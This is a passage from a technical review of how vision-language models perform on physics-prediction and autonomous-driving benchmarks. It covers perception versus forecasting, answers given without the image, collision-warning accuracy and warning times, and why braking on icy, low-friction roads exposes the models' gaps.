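*Does Physics Knowledge Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Bagdonaviciute and Vineet, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o1 and four smaller open models on simulated scenes. The Physion videos stop before showing whether a moving object reaches a target. Physion++ adds hidden properties such as mass and friction, which viewers must infer from how objects move. The questions were true or false, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 54.7%, and the weakest model scored 36.1%.

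The researchers also asked simpler questions about each video. Some tested perception, such as whether a wall had a hole in it. Others tested understanding of physics, such as which way an object would move next. If poor vision were the main problem, models should predict better on the videos where they passed all the perception questions. The difference was small, from 2.5 points worse to 3.4 points better. Passing the physics questions mattered more for two models. o1 scored 60.1% on the videos where it passed them all and 48.6% on the rest, and the gap for VideoLLaVA was 8.8 points.

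Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that the models have separate perception and physics skills but fail to combine them. Their data support a weaker claim, that these perception skills were not enough to produce good forecasts. The data don't show why, because hardly anything can correlate with forecasts that are close to chance.

Results were less discouraging on their third dataset, CLEVRER, which has videos of colliding objects. Its main questions are counterfactual, asking what would have happened if something had been different, and even o1 got full marks on only 21 of 100 videos. But o1 did better at predicting what would happen next, which is closer to what a driver needs. It answered 69 of the 100 prediction questions correctly, compared with 45 for GPT-4o.

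Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, built a broader benchmark from six simulators. Some of its tasks combine several events, such as two balls hitting a third from different directions. The best of the 11 models in the main run scored 40.2% on such a collision task, while people scored 84.0%. To separate perception from prediction, the researchers kept only the items for which every model they compared had answered all the relevant perception questions correctly. This changed accuracy on collisions, sliding and falling by −1.1 to +4.0 percentage points.

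That agrees with the Physion result and is harder to explain as guessing, since some models did far better than chance on some of the simpler tasks. However, the perception questions may have been too coarse. A model can correctly answer that a ball is moving left without being able to estimate its speed, and *QuantiPhy* found that most models estimate speed poorly. Some apparent reasoning errors may therefore come from measuring motion inaccurately.

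In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) instead examined the internal workings of open models, in which a vision encoder turns images into numbers for the language model. They showed the models possible and impossible events from a benchmark called GRASP, such as a dropped ball that falls or one that stops in mid-air. When asked whether an event was plausible, no model averaged more than 54%, while people score about 80%.

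They then trained a small classifier, or probe, to sort the videos using only the vision encoder's output. The best probe, which used InternVL2.5-78B's encoder, reached 85.0%. In all nine models, probes on the vision encoder did better than probes on the last layer of the language model when it was given a detailed prompt. The encoders had captured much of the relevant information, but the language models lost some of it and used the rest poorly.

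Unlike the full models, the probes were trained on other videos of the same 16 scenes, so they could learn what impossible events look like in each scene. Every probe also performed at chance on IntPhys 2, a more realistic benchmark. The encoders seem to have failed to capture the important cues in those videos, and a better language model could not have made up for that.

In an easier test from the same study, accuracy depended heavily on how the model produced its answer. When asked which of four directions a ball was rolling in, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 99.4% of the time if the researchers took the option it gave the highest probability, but only 41.7% of the time if it first described the video in words. The information was available to the model, but writing the description apparently often kept it from using that information.

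### What "memorised physics" can mean

*QuantiPhy* concludes that models mostly memorise rather than reason. This conclusion could mean several things, and each would cause a different failure on a slippery road.

A model may recall typical values instead of measuring motion. The basketball answer of 9.8 m/s² is the best example, and the scores without video show that such guesses earn a lot of credit. A model that guesses this way would predict roughly the same stopping distance on every road surface.

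A model may instead have learned a rule but fail to apply it. The clearest support comes from InPhyRe, where most models could state the conservation laws but often misapplied them. The results of Gao and colleagues and of Bagdonaviciute and Vineet fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the models had never learned the rule. A model with this weakness would answer that cars take longer to stop on ice, yet still wrongly predict that a car on ice will stop safely.

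A third possibility is that the model matches the scene to similar ones from its training. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL predicted the result of dropping an object with 95.3% accuracy in one simulator and 59.2% in another. Objects fall for the same reason in both, although one set of scenes may have been harder. The researchers also found that models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones, which suggests that irrelevant differences in appearance can affect answers. A model that matches scenes this way might do well on a snowy road, which looks like many winter videos, and badly on black ice.

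These explanations can all be true of the same model. GPT-5.1 measured the yellow car properly in one run and used a remembered ratio in another.

### Newer models, training and tools

Newer models have narrowed some of the gaps. Gao and colleagues tested several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 items per task in mid-2025. On Physion scenes of collisions and sliding, scores rose from 47–60% to 60–79%. In a driving simulator, accuracy at predicting the result of a movement such as a left turn rose from 60% to 81–85%, though people scored 98%. The researchers saw little progress on the more advanced prediction tasks. Size also helps. In *QuantiPhy*'s 2025 results, Qwen3-VL scored 29.0% with 2 billion parameters and 46.0% with 32 billion.

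Training aimed at motion has brought smaller gains. *MotionEnhancer* (2026) uses a video-generating model to improve how a VLM represents movement. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's average score on MotionBench, a test of motion recognition, by 3.1% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. These gains don't show that the models' forecasts would also improve.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* trains models differently, by checking whether the estimated speed doubles when the given length doubles. This check doesn't require the true speed, so training data is easy to produce. The same idea could apply to roads, since braking distance should double when μ halves. On its own, though, the check would also reward a model that multiplies every car's length by 0.4 without looking at the video.

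Tools may be the more promising way to fix poor measurement. GPT-5.1 answered accurately about the yellow car when it used image-analysis code to locate the car's edges and then did simple arithmetic. It failed when it skipped the measurement. An engineer could make the measuring step compulsory instead of leaving it optional for the model.

None of these scores covers the strongest models of autumn 2026. In June 2026, the newest model on *QuantiPhy*'s leaderboard was still GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* queried eight models on 30 August 2026, but these were also older or smaller, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

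Stanford's *The QuantiPhy Challenge* (2026), a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, opened the benchmark to newer models. One track allows any model and the other requires publicly available weights. Both rank entries only by accuracy on the original questions, not on the versions with false quantities or missing videos, so a team could win with better guesses. Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark that Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* tracks, makes guessing less rewarding by pairing videos that look almost the same but have opposite correct answers to the same question. A model that gives the typical answer to both gets one wrong.

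## DriveBench and later tests: do driving answers come from the image?

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same guessing in road scenes. Its benchmark, DriveBench, checks whether a VLM answers driving questions from the camera image or from general knowledge and clues in the wording.

### Four tasks, with and without the image

Xie and colleagues took their questions from DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about recorded drives. Perception questions ask what another road user is doing now, such as turning left. Prediction questions ask what will happen next, such as whether an object will be in the car's path. Planning questions ask what the car should do, and behaviour questions ask how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go.

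Xie and colleagues compared 12 models: GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two models fine-tuned for driving. They tested the models in 17 settings, using the original image, 15 kinds of damaged image, and a black image that left only the text. The damage included fog, snow, rain, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur and faulty data transmission. The benchmark has 19,200 images and 20,498 questions with answers.

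The table shows scores for four of the models. Each cell gives the score with the original image, the average with damaged images, and the score with no image. GPT-3.5 scored the replies using a detailed rubric and a description of the scene.

| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 / 35 / 36 | 51 / 50 / 49 | 76 / 75 / 73 | 45 / 44 / 50 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 30 / 27 / 18 | 49 / 43 / 6 | 61 / 63 / 53 | 51 / 50 / 39 |
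| InternVL2-8B | 32 / 33 / 34 | 46 / 38 / 49 | 53 / 55 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 20 |
| DriveLM (tuned for driving) | 17 / 16 / 9 | 44 / 40 / 5 | 69 / 68 / 65 | 43 / 40 / 28 |

Damaging the images changed most of the models' scores very little. People's scores on the multiple-choice questions fell from 48 to 38 on perception and from 70 to 54 on behaviour, which shows that the damage hid useful information.

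GPT-4o scores about the same without an image as with one. Xie and colleagues write that this is true of scores in general, but it does not hold for every model. Across the 12 models and four tasks, removing the image lowered the score in 30 of 48 cases and raised it in the other 18. On the prediction task, four models lost more than 35 points. Some of them may have declined to answer, which is the right response to a black image but probably scores low.

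Accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions was just as mixed. GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the image and 59.5% without it, while Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without the image. People scored 93.3% with the image.

### How a blind answer earns marks

In one of the paper's examples, the model must choose whether the object at position (480, 520) in the image is going ahead, turning left or turning right. With the image, it picks "going ahead", and its explanation is that the object appears to be a car in the centre of its lane, facing forward. Without the image, it picks the same option, and its explanation is that the position is near the centre of the picture, so the object is probably a vehicle on the road and most likely going ahead. The coordinates in the question were enough to make the answer without the image plausible.

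Guesses like this are often right when one answer is much more common than the others. In DriveLM's original multiple-choice behaviour questions, 78.6% of the correct answers are "going ahead". Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but probably not completely. They found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" to the perception questions whatever the image showed, and its larger version scored exactly 50.0% both with and without images. If about half the correct answers are still "going ahead", GPT-4o's 59% is only about nine points better than always giving that answer, so it gets little from the images and its score has little room to fall without them.

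The scoring method can also hide the fault. Two common measures, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4, count the words and phrases that a reply shares with a reference answer, so they treat "the car will stop before the obstacle" and "the car will not stop before the obstacle" as nearly identical. The DriveLM model far outscored the others on ROUGE-L for prediction, but GPT-3.5, used as a judge, gave higher marks to GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B. Xie and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly taught DriveLM the dataset's answer format. Using a language model as a judge does not fully solve the problem, because its marks changed with the instructions it received.

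Many of the models could recognize bad conditions if asked. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly named the type of weather damage 76.7% of the time. When Xie and colleagues mentioned snow in the perception questions, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by 32 points and GPT-4o's by 8. Models also sometimes replied that the image was too unclear to answer. So a model may be able to identify snow and still answer as if it were not there until the text mentions it. InPhyRe found a similar language bias when exemplars included answers.

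### Shuffled options and the next 12 seconds

In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer driving questions consistently and whether they can work out what will happen next. Their benchmark, FutureVQA, contains about 2,700 questions that human annotators wrote about driving clips.

To test consistency, the researchers showed each model the relevant image and asked the same question several times with the four options in a different order. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly every time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.2% on a single attempt to 66.1%, and CogVLM's fell from 53.1% to 29.3%.

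Much of that fall comes from guesses that succeed once but not repeatedly. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected scores are:

**one attempt: k + (1 − k)/4**

**four attempts, all correct: k + (1 − k)/256**

GPT-4o's score of 76.2% gives k = 0.68 and a predicted score of 68% over four attempts, close to its actual 66.1%. The same calculation predicts 38% for CogVLM, well above its actual 29.3%, so the order of the options probably changed some of CogVLM's answers that were not pure guesses.

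In the forecasting test, the models saw five seconds of images, one per second, and answered questions about the scene 1 to 12 seconds later. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on every attempt. The last two rows show one of the researchers' own models before and after the training they propose.

| Model | Relevant image shown | 1 s ahead | 4 s ahead | 12 s ahead |
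|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 59.1 | 41.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1 | 61.9 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
| LLaVA-Video | 58.1 | 53.7 | 46.5 | 43.4 |
| Base model | 63.5 | 60.2 | 48.2 | 38.1 |
| Base model after training | 64.0 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |

GPT-4o beat LLaVA-Video when it could see the relevant image but did worse when forecasting four seconds ahead or more. Chang and colleagues conclude that understanding an image well does not guarantee good forecasts. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because nobody can know exactly what traffic will do in 12 seconds. We can't tell from the scores how much of the loss a better forecaster could prevent.

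Slippery roads make these longer forecasts more important. Braking from speed v to a stop takes v/(μg) seconds, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. With a reaction time of 1 s, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 3.6 s to stop when μ is 0.8 and about 7.8 s when μ is 0.3, so the system has to recognize the danger about 4 s earlier on the slippery road.

The proposed training, called FutureAgent, needs no human labels. The original model first describes a later frame of a driving video. A copy then learns to produce the same description from earlier frames alone, with less weight on frames further in the future. The trained model describes the coming seconds one at a time before it answers. Average accuracy over the 12 seconds rose from 46.1% to 50.1% for one base model and from 38.6% to 41.4% for another.

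These gains are modest, and the step-by-step answers take longer, which matters in a moving car. The training also passes on the original model's mistakes. If its descriptions never include ice, the new model won't learn from them to predict a slide.

### Does good perception go with good decisions?

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of which was called AutoDriDM, contains 6,650 multiple-choice questions about front-camera images. Some questions are about a single object, such as which one matters most or what it is doing. Others are about the whole scene, including weather, light and special factors such as roadworks. The rest are about the best driving action or whether a given action is safe.

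GPT-4.1 had the highest average score. It identified the weather and light correctly 92.5% of the time but chose the best action only 57.0% of the time. The 90-billion-parameter Llama model scored 91.8% and 45.1%.

Tang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between success on one task and success on another for each model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Most were between −0.2 and 0.2, so they conclude that better perception does not reliably lead to better decisions.

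This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that almost always gets the weather right makes too few errors for a clear comparison. Across the 11 models in the paper's main results, scores for choosing the best action have a correlation of about 0.76 with scores for recognizing what an object is doing, but only about 0.11 with scores for recognizing weather and light. Eleven models are a small sample, and many of the decisions may not have depended on the weather. Still, a high score for recognizing snow is a poor reason to expect good driving decisions on snow.

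Tang and colleagues also tested 60 pairs of nearly identical images. If a model is right on half of the individual images and its errors are independent, it should get both images right in a quarter of the pairs. Almost all the models got fewer pairs right than this calculation predicts, though the gap was statistically clear for only some. The researchers suspect that irrelevant features shared by both images influenced the models' decisions. That would be a serious weakness when two roads look alike but only one has enough salt.

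### Snow in the picture and grip on the road

DriveBench adds snow to an image but keeps the question and its reference answer, so a model does well if the snow makes no difference to its reply. This is a reasonable test of perception, because a car turning left is still turning left in the snow. But it doesn't test braking. In the earlier example of a car at 72 km/h, the stopping distance is 46 m at μ = 0.8 and 88 m at μ = 0.3. A model could pass the snow test and still assume the car will stop in 46 m.

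What the camera sees and how well the tyres grip can change separately:

| | Good grip | Poor grip |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | Dry road in sunshine | Black ice on a clear night |
| View obscured by snow | Snow falling on a well-salted road | Snow falling on packed snow |

Adding snow to a picture of a dry road tests how a model handles the difference between the two rows. To forecast braking, the model must also handle the difference between the two columns, even when the view stays the same.

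In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked yes-or-no questions whose answers may depend on the weather, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They took 24 clear scenes and made versions with fog, rain and snow. Six open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, changed their answer between the clear and altered versions in 29.2% of pairs on average, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream 2B to 39.3% for PaliGemma 3B.

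Gangisetty and colleagues consider this too little sensitivity, but some answers should stay the same, so the ideal figure is below 100%. A model can also change its answers often without being accurate. PaliGemma changed its answers most but got 66.7% of the weather questions right, compared with 78.3% for LLaVA-OV. The researchers also found that some explanations mentioned wet roads when the image showed none. Their answer key comes from labels such as weather and time of day, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can adjust braking to a known friction coefficient (μ).

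No driving benchmark published by autumn 2026 appears to vary friction while keeping the view constant. The closest is *VehDyn*, which Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built by linking a driving simulator to detailed software for vehicle motion. However, the road's material and wetness change with its friction, as they do in the simulations of Yang and colleagues. VehDyn's four friction coefficients range from 0.85 down to 0.50, so it doesn't include ice. Wang and colleagues also compared 11 earlier driving datasets and found that none controlled friction.

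VehDyn tests video world models, which generate a video of what happens next, rather than VLMs that answer questions. One measure checks whether the car's acceleration in the generated video stays within the limit set by the friction coefficient μ. Real simulator footage passed in only 90% of frames, because recovering motion from video is imperfect. The best model reached 74%. Another model, Epona, reached only 39%, although its videos followed the correct trend well when conditions such as speed changed.

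DrivingWorld did best overall on the measures of vehicle dynamics. But it and the other models designed for driving also received the car's trajectory or position as input, which may have contained much of what they had to predict.

A benchmark that kept the view constant while grip varied would have to indicate the grip another way, such as with a wheel-slip signal or a stated friction coefficient (μ).

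### Fine-tuning, video, better scoring and newer models

DriveBench gives little reason to think that fine-tuning a VLM on driving data is enough. Dolphins, fine-tuned mainly on one driving dataset, scored under 10 on perception questions from another. A fine-tuned model may also learn to answer from clues in the wording of the questions. In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the robotaxi company Zoox on machine-written multiple-choice questions. Even without images, its accuracy was 66.9% above random guessing. After the researchers removed clues from the wording and changed the training method, that advantage fell to 2.9%.

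*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its fine-tuned model averaged 53.96 on tests of spatial understanding, compared with 52.99 for the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B, and kept most of its general knowledge. The paper suggests that the model may cope better with rare situations, but a one-point lead on spatial tests is weak evidence about slippery roads.

Video should especially help models judge grip, because it can show a car ahead braking hard without slowing much. LLaVA-Video's forecasts also lost less accuracy over time than GPT-4o's. However, Xie and colleagues found the same general weakness when they gave models several frames instead of one. *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (2025) reports that models sometimes gave general safety advice regardless of what the video showed, and that fine-tuned versions mentioned objects that were not there.

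Comparing a model's planned path with recorded drives can miss how much the model relies on the camera image. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the image from a model that plans the car's path (*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*). Its average path error against recorded drives rose only from 31 to 33 cm, because it still received the car's speed and recent movement. But in a simulator where the car followed the model's plans, the safety score fell by 14.6%. In one run, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had the image but kept going when it did not.

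The simulator results are noisy, though. The car crashed in 77% of scenarios even with normal images, and rearranging blocks of the image data raised the safety score by 8%. A test in which the car must act is still more informative than a written explanation, because the model's stated reasons may not match the path it plans.

Most of the models in these studies are old by late 2026. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), a separate project from DriveBench, tested four newer ones by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past halfway. A model could hardly complete such a course without using the camera, so this is good evidence that Astra's driving depended on the camera images.

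It provides much less evidence about grip, because the car moved slowly. At 2 m/s, the braking distance is about 0.3 m with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and only 2 m with a coefficient of 0.1. No published test appears to show how any of these four models predicts a collision on ice with a measured friction coefficient.

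## Collision warning from road images: what VLMs add

A model that forecasts motion poorly can still make a useful alarm if it can tell dangerous moments from safe ones and the danger is visible early enough before the crash. Conventional detectors look for kinds of object that their developers chose in advance, so they can miss a deer, fallen cargo or a cloud of smoke. A VLM's broader training covers many such things, and an engineer can ask it about "a hazard on the road" without listing them. It can also describe the danger, so a person can check whether an alarm had a sensible cause.

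### Recall, precision and warning time

Suppose a system is tested on 100 dashcam clips, 20 of which lead to a crash. It raises an alarm on 24 clips, 16 of which lead to a crash. Its recall, the share of crashes it predicts, is 16/20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 16/24, or 67%. The other eight alarms are false, so the system raises false alarms on 10% of the 80 normal clips.

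Precision falls when crashes are rare. If only 20 clips in 10,000 led to a crash, the same system would still catch 16 of them but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would drop below 2%. Researchers often test on sets in which half the clips lead to a crash, so they report much higher precision than a driver would experience.

Warning time is the time from the alarm to the moment of contact if nobody reacts. For a stationary obstacle, dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the shortest warning that still lets the car stop:

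**T = t + v/(2μg)**

Here T is the warning time in seconds, and the other symbols are as in the stopping-distance formula. With a reaction time of 1 s, a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 2.3 s of warning on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8), 4.4 s at μ = 0.3 and 11.2 s on ice (μ = 0.1). An alarm three seconds before contact is early enough on dry asphalt but too late on ice.

### Rare hazards without a list of objects

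The CLIP detector in *Vision and Language* tests the claim about rare hazards most directly, because it was not trained on any of them. The paper uses about 200 dashcam videos from COOOL, a benchmark of unexpected hazards, and a similar amount of normal driving. For each of seven hazard types, the detector compares every frame with one sentence describing the hazard and another describing normal driving. It raises an alarm when the difference between the two CLIP scores passes a threshold.

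The detector did best on low visibility, such as dense fog or smoke, where the hazard and the alarm were both present for 67% of the time that either was. The figure was 53% for animals, 23% for road debris and 4% for emergency scenes. The researchers suggest that small debris gets lost when CLIP shrinks the image, and that flashing lights are hard to recognize from single frames.

With all seven hazard types combined, the detector raised an alarm in 96% of the hazard videos, but also in 66% of the normal ones. Because an alarm at any point in a hazard video counted as a success, a detector with such a high false alarm rate will get many successes by luck. When the researchers also required a general "hazard" sentence to pass its threshold, the detector raised false alarms in only 30% of normal videos and still caught 92% of the hazards.

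These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds on the test videos. Wording also mattered a lot. Changing "road work ahead" to "construction zone", and rewording the matching description of normal driving, cut the overall score for roadworks from 0.564 to 0.305. The study gives no warning times and no comparison with a conventional detector, and its seven hazard types do not include ice.

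### Alarms one to three seconds before a crash

In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Explainable Vehicle Collision Prediction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how well a VLM can warn at fixed times before a crash. They fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2, an open video model with about 8 billion parameters, on five-second dashcam clips that stop one, two or three seconds before contact. The model describes the scene, then answers whether a collision is likely. Each test set has 600 clips, half of them from normal driving.

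The table compares it with the best baseline, Swin Transformer, an image network that gives no explanation. The baseline's figures are in brackets. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Time before crash | Recall | Precision | False alarms on normal clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 87.0% (84.0%) | 87.3% (81.8%) | 12.7% (18.7%) |
| 2 s | 95.3% (81.3%) | 79.4% (81.9%) | 24.7% (18.0%) |
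| 3 s | 78.0% (80.7%) | 84.2% (79.1%) | 14.7% (21.3%) |

The VLM was more accurate overall than the baseline at every horizon, but at three seconds it led by only two points and missed slightly more crashes. Even its lowest false-alarm rate is too high for drivers to tolerate. If everyday driving resembled the normal clips, a car that checked one clip every five seconds would give about 90 false alarms an hour.

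Broad knowledge contributed less than training on the task. Before fine-tuning, the same VLM averaged 67% accuracy, and asking it to describe the scene first reduced that to 56%. Its false alarm rate rose from about 4% at a one-second horizon to 44% at two seconds, then fell back to 4% at three. Normal clips contain no crash from which to measure a horizon, so something else must have changed between the tests.

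Processing uses up much of the warning time. The model took 2.8 s per clip on a workstation with two graphics processors, so if a clip ended 3 s before the crash, the alarm would arrive 0.2 s before contact. Zhang and colleagues then trained a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for the original, but took only 1.2 s, which would leave 1.8 s of warning. With a reaction time of 1 s, a car could then stop for a stationary obstacle from about 45 km/h on dry asphalt, but only from about 17 km/h at μ = 0.3.

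The crash clips and the normal clips come from two different collections, so the model may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. The researchers gave all the clips the same length and frame rate and checked that both collections covered similar conditions. In a further test, they relabelled as safe the crashes that involved only other vehicles. A model that only recognized the collection would get those clips wrong, but accuracy rose from 87.2% to 91.7%. The strength of this evidence depends on how many clips changed label, which the researchers do not state.

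The written explanations also need care, because even an accurate description of the scene may not be the reason for the alarm. A reader can catch only obvious errors, such as a mention of a car that isn't there. A text-only language model wrote the descriptions used in training. For crashes, it used labels giving the cause and whether the camera car was involved, and for normal driving it used the label "collision-free". People checked 800 of these descriptions and found no serious errors.

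*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) tests collision detection on videos from different sources than those used in training. Its detector, VLAAD, adds small trainable parts to XCLIP, a version of CLIP for video. On 1,000 real dashcam clips, half with collisions, VLAAD reached an AUC of 0.766. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random collision clip higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. XCLIP without the added parts scored 0.499, and LLaVA-Next, a much larger VLM that the researchers fine-tuned, scored 0.533.

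Language helped, since VLAAD's AUC fell to 0.721 when it was trained without captions. But training on driving videos accounted for most of the improvement over XCLIP, which again suggests that general knowledge is a starting point but isn't enough on its own for collision warning.

VLAAD's training labels show only whether a clip contains a collision, not when it happens. VLAAD therefore splits each clip into short pieces and bases the clip's score mostly on the highest-scoring ones, which teaches the detector to react to the dangerous moment. In one example, the score jumps while a deer is on the road and stays near zero before and after, so the timing is precise but there is little advance warning. The example clips also include the collision itself, so a high AUC may partly reflect recognizing an impact that has already happened.

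Koran and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 72.6%, but no false-alarm rate and no warning time in seconds. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues separate results by weather, even though Zhang and colleagues' clips include rain and snow.

### Using a danger score to train the driver

A danger score can also influence how a driving program learns. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests this in simulation. The program, called a policy, chooses how to steer and accelerate. It learns by trial and error, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. The penalty normally comes only once contact has begun, so the paper uses CLIP to provide an earlier signal. CLIP is frozen, meaning that training does not change it.

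CLIP compares each camera frame with four sentences about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and gives each pair a similarity between −1 and 1. Rescaling the four similarities to between 0 and 1 and averaging them gives the danger score, c.

Training also sets a budget, d, for the average cost per drive. To enforce it, the method puts a price, λ, on each unit of cost and adjusts that price after every round of training:

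**λ ← λ + η₁(J − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ)**

J is the average cost per drive in the latest round, c̄ is the average danger score and τ is a threshold, set at 0.5. The step sizes η₁ and η₂ are 0.035 and 0.01. The first bracket raises the penalty weight after the policy has exceeded its cost limit of 25. The second raises it when the images look dangerous, even if the car has hit nothing. A higher weight makes the policy more cautious. CLIP also compares the frames with four sentences about safe driving. The result adds to the reward, but a confidence setting reduces its influence when the comparison is inconclusive.

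The early-warning term is very small. If J is 35, the first part of the published formula adds 0.35 to λ, while a danger score of 0.60 adds 0.001. On a simulated racetrack, removing this term changed the average cost from 40.2 to 40.7, which could easily be chance. Any benefit from the full system may therefore come mainly from the extra reward for safe-looking driving.

The main test of the method beyond the racetrack used MetaDrive, a traffic simulator. The table gives the percentage of test drives that ended in a "catastrophe", meaning a cost above four times the budget. The baseline is the same learning method without CLIP.

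| Maps | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | includes zero |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | −26 to −5 |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | includes zero |
| Hard, with λ starting at 0.5 | 33% | 25% | −26 to +11 |

The benefit is clear only on the medium maps. Tetteh and Fleming explain that merging cars are visible there for several steps before a collision, while on the easy maps the camera rarely shows danger until impact. The interval for the medium result understates the uncertainty, because the 100 drives per method come from only five training runs, one of which did worse with CLIP.

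The paper gives two explanations for the hard maps. Roundabouts and junctions hide other vehicles until a crash is almost unavoidable, so the camera gives no early sign. Training was also unstable, with λ ending between 0.10 and 0.93. The run with the lowest λ had the most catastrophes, at 55%. Since the average danger score was about 0.60 in all five runs, the paper attributes the problem to the adjustment of λ and not to CLIP.

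A follow-up test makes the explanation based on λ less convincing. When λ started at 0.5, the same run ended with the highest λ of the five, 1.57, and still had 55% catastrophes. The steady danger score also suggests a problem with CLIP. It was almost identical for a policy that later had no catastrophes and one that had 55%, so on average it did not separate safe from dangerous driving.

The method does not alert a driver, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for such an alert. It gives the warning time on the racetrack only as "several timesteps". The simulator runs 25 steps per second, so five steps would last a fifth of a second. The three MetaDrive levels differ in traffic and road layout, but not in grip.

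Koran and colleagues instead gave VLAAD's score to an existing driving program, TransFuser++, as an extra input. They trained VLAAD on infractions that TransFuser++ had committed in a simulator, mostly collisions with other vehicles. The driving score rose by 14%, but only from 4.44 to 5.07 out of 100, and collisions fell from 1.65 to 1.61 per kilometre. With a version of VLAAD that was less precise about when danger occurred, collisions rose to 1.87 per kilometre, which was worse than with no VLAAD score at all.

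*Vision and Language* reports a similar problem with a program that plans the car's path. Adding whole-image features from CLIP and another vision model, DINOv2, increased the average path error over five seconds by 30%. The researchers suggest that such features capture the type of scene but lose the exact positions a planner needs.

### Recognizing a scene or predicting motion

A warning system can estimate where vehicles are heading and whether they will meet, or it can recognize the kind of scene that tends to come before a crash. The CLIP hazard detector and Tetteh and Fleming's danger score can only recognize such scenes, because they assess one image at a time. In a single image, a car 60 m ahead can look the same whether the gap is closing at 20 m/s or not at all.

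In Tetteh and Fleming's system, the policy also receives information about the car's own movement, so it can learn by trial and error when to brake. But the braking it learns depends on the grip in the simulator. A policy trained only on surfaces with good grip would not learn to leave a longer gap on ice.

VLAAD and the model of Zhang and colleagues take video as input, so they could use motion, but neither study tests whether they do. Shuffling the frames, as *InfiniteWorld* did, would be a simple check. If the alarms stayed the same, the system would be relying on the scene's appearance. The estimates are harder to check because Zhang and colleagues found no public crash videos with the vehicles' speeds and positions.

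On familiar roads, recognizing scenes may be enough to predict collisions. Dry roads have fairly similar grip, so the same traffic, speed and gap usually lead to the same outcome. A model can learn that a car cutting in closely often comes before a crash without calculating braking distance.

That connection does not hold on ice. A model trained mostly on dry roads would learn that the situation in the earlier example, with a stopped car 60 m ahead, is usually safe, and black ice may give it no visual cue to change that forecast.

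The timing of the training clips makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues' crash clips start at most eight seconds before the crash. At μ = 0.1, a driver at 72 km/h needs a warning 11.2 s before contact, when the car is still 224 m from the obstacle. No crash clip starts that early, so the model has no example of an obstacle that far away being an urgent danger.

Visible snow is a more hopeful case, because a model trained on enough winter crashes could learn to warn earlier whenever it sees snow, without calculating anything. It would probably give false alarms on well-salted roads, and it would still miss black ice. The CLIP detector's success with fog and smoke is not evidence that a model can judge grip.

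Measuring motion accurately would not be enough either, because a car needs earlier warning when grip is low. Many conventional systems calculate the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, and warn when it drops below a fixed threshold. A threshold of 2.5 s would give the car in the example just enough time on dry asphalt, but at μ = 0.3 the car needs 4.4 s. A VLM may therefore be more useful for identifying the surface, as in VLM-CASE, than for predicting the crash.

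## EMMA, Alpamayo and other models that plan the car's path

A vision-language-action model plans where the car should be at each moment over the next few seconds, and other software steers and brakes to follow that path. The path itself therefore has to allow for ice, through a lower speed or earlier braking.

### EMMA: a path written as text

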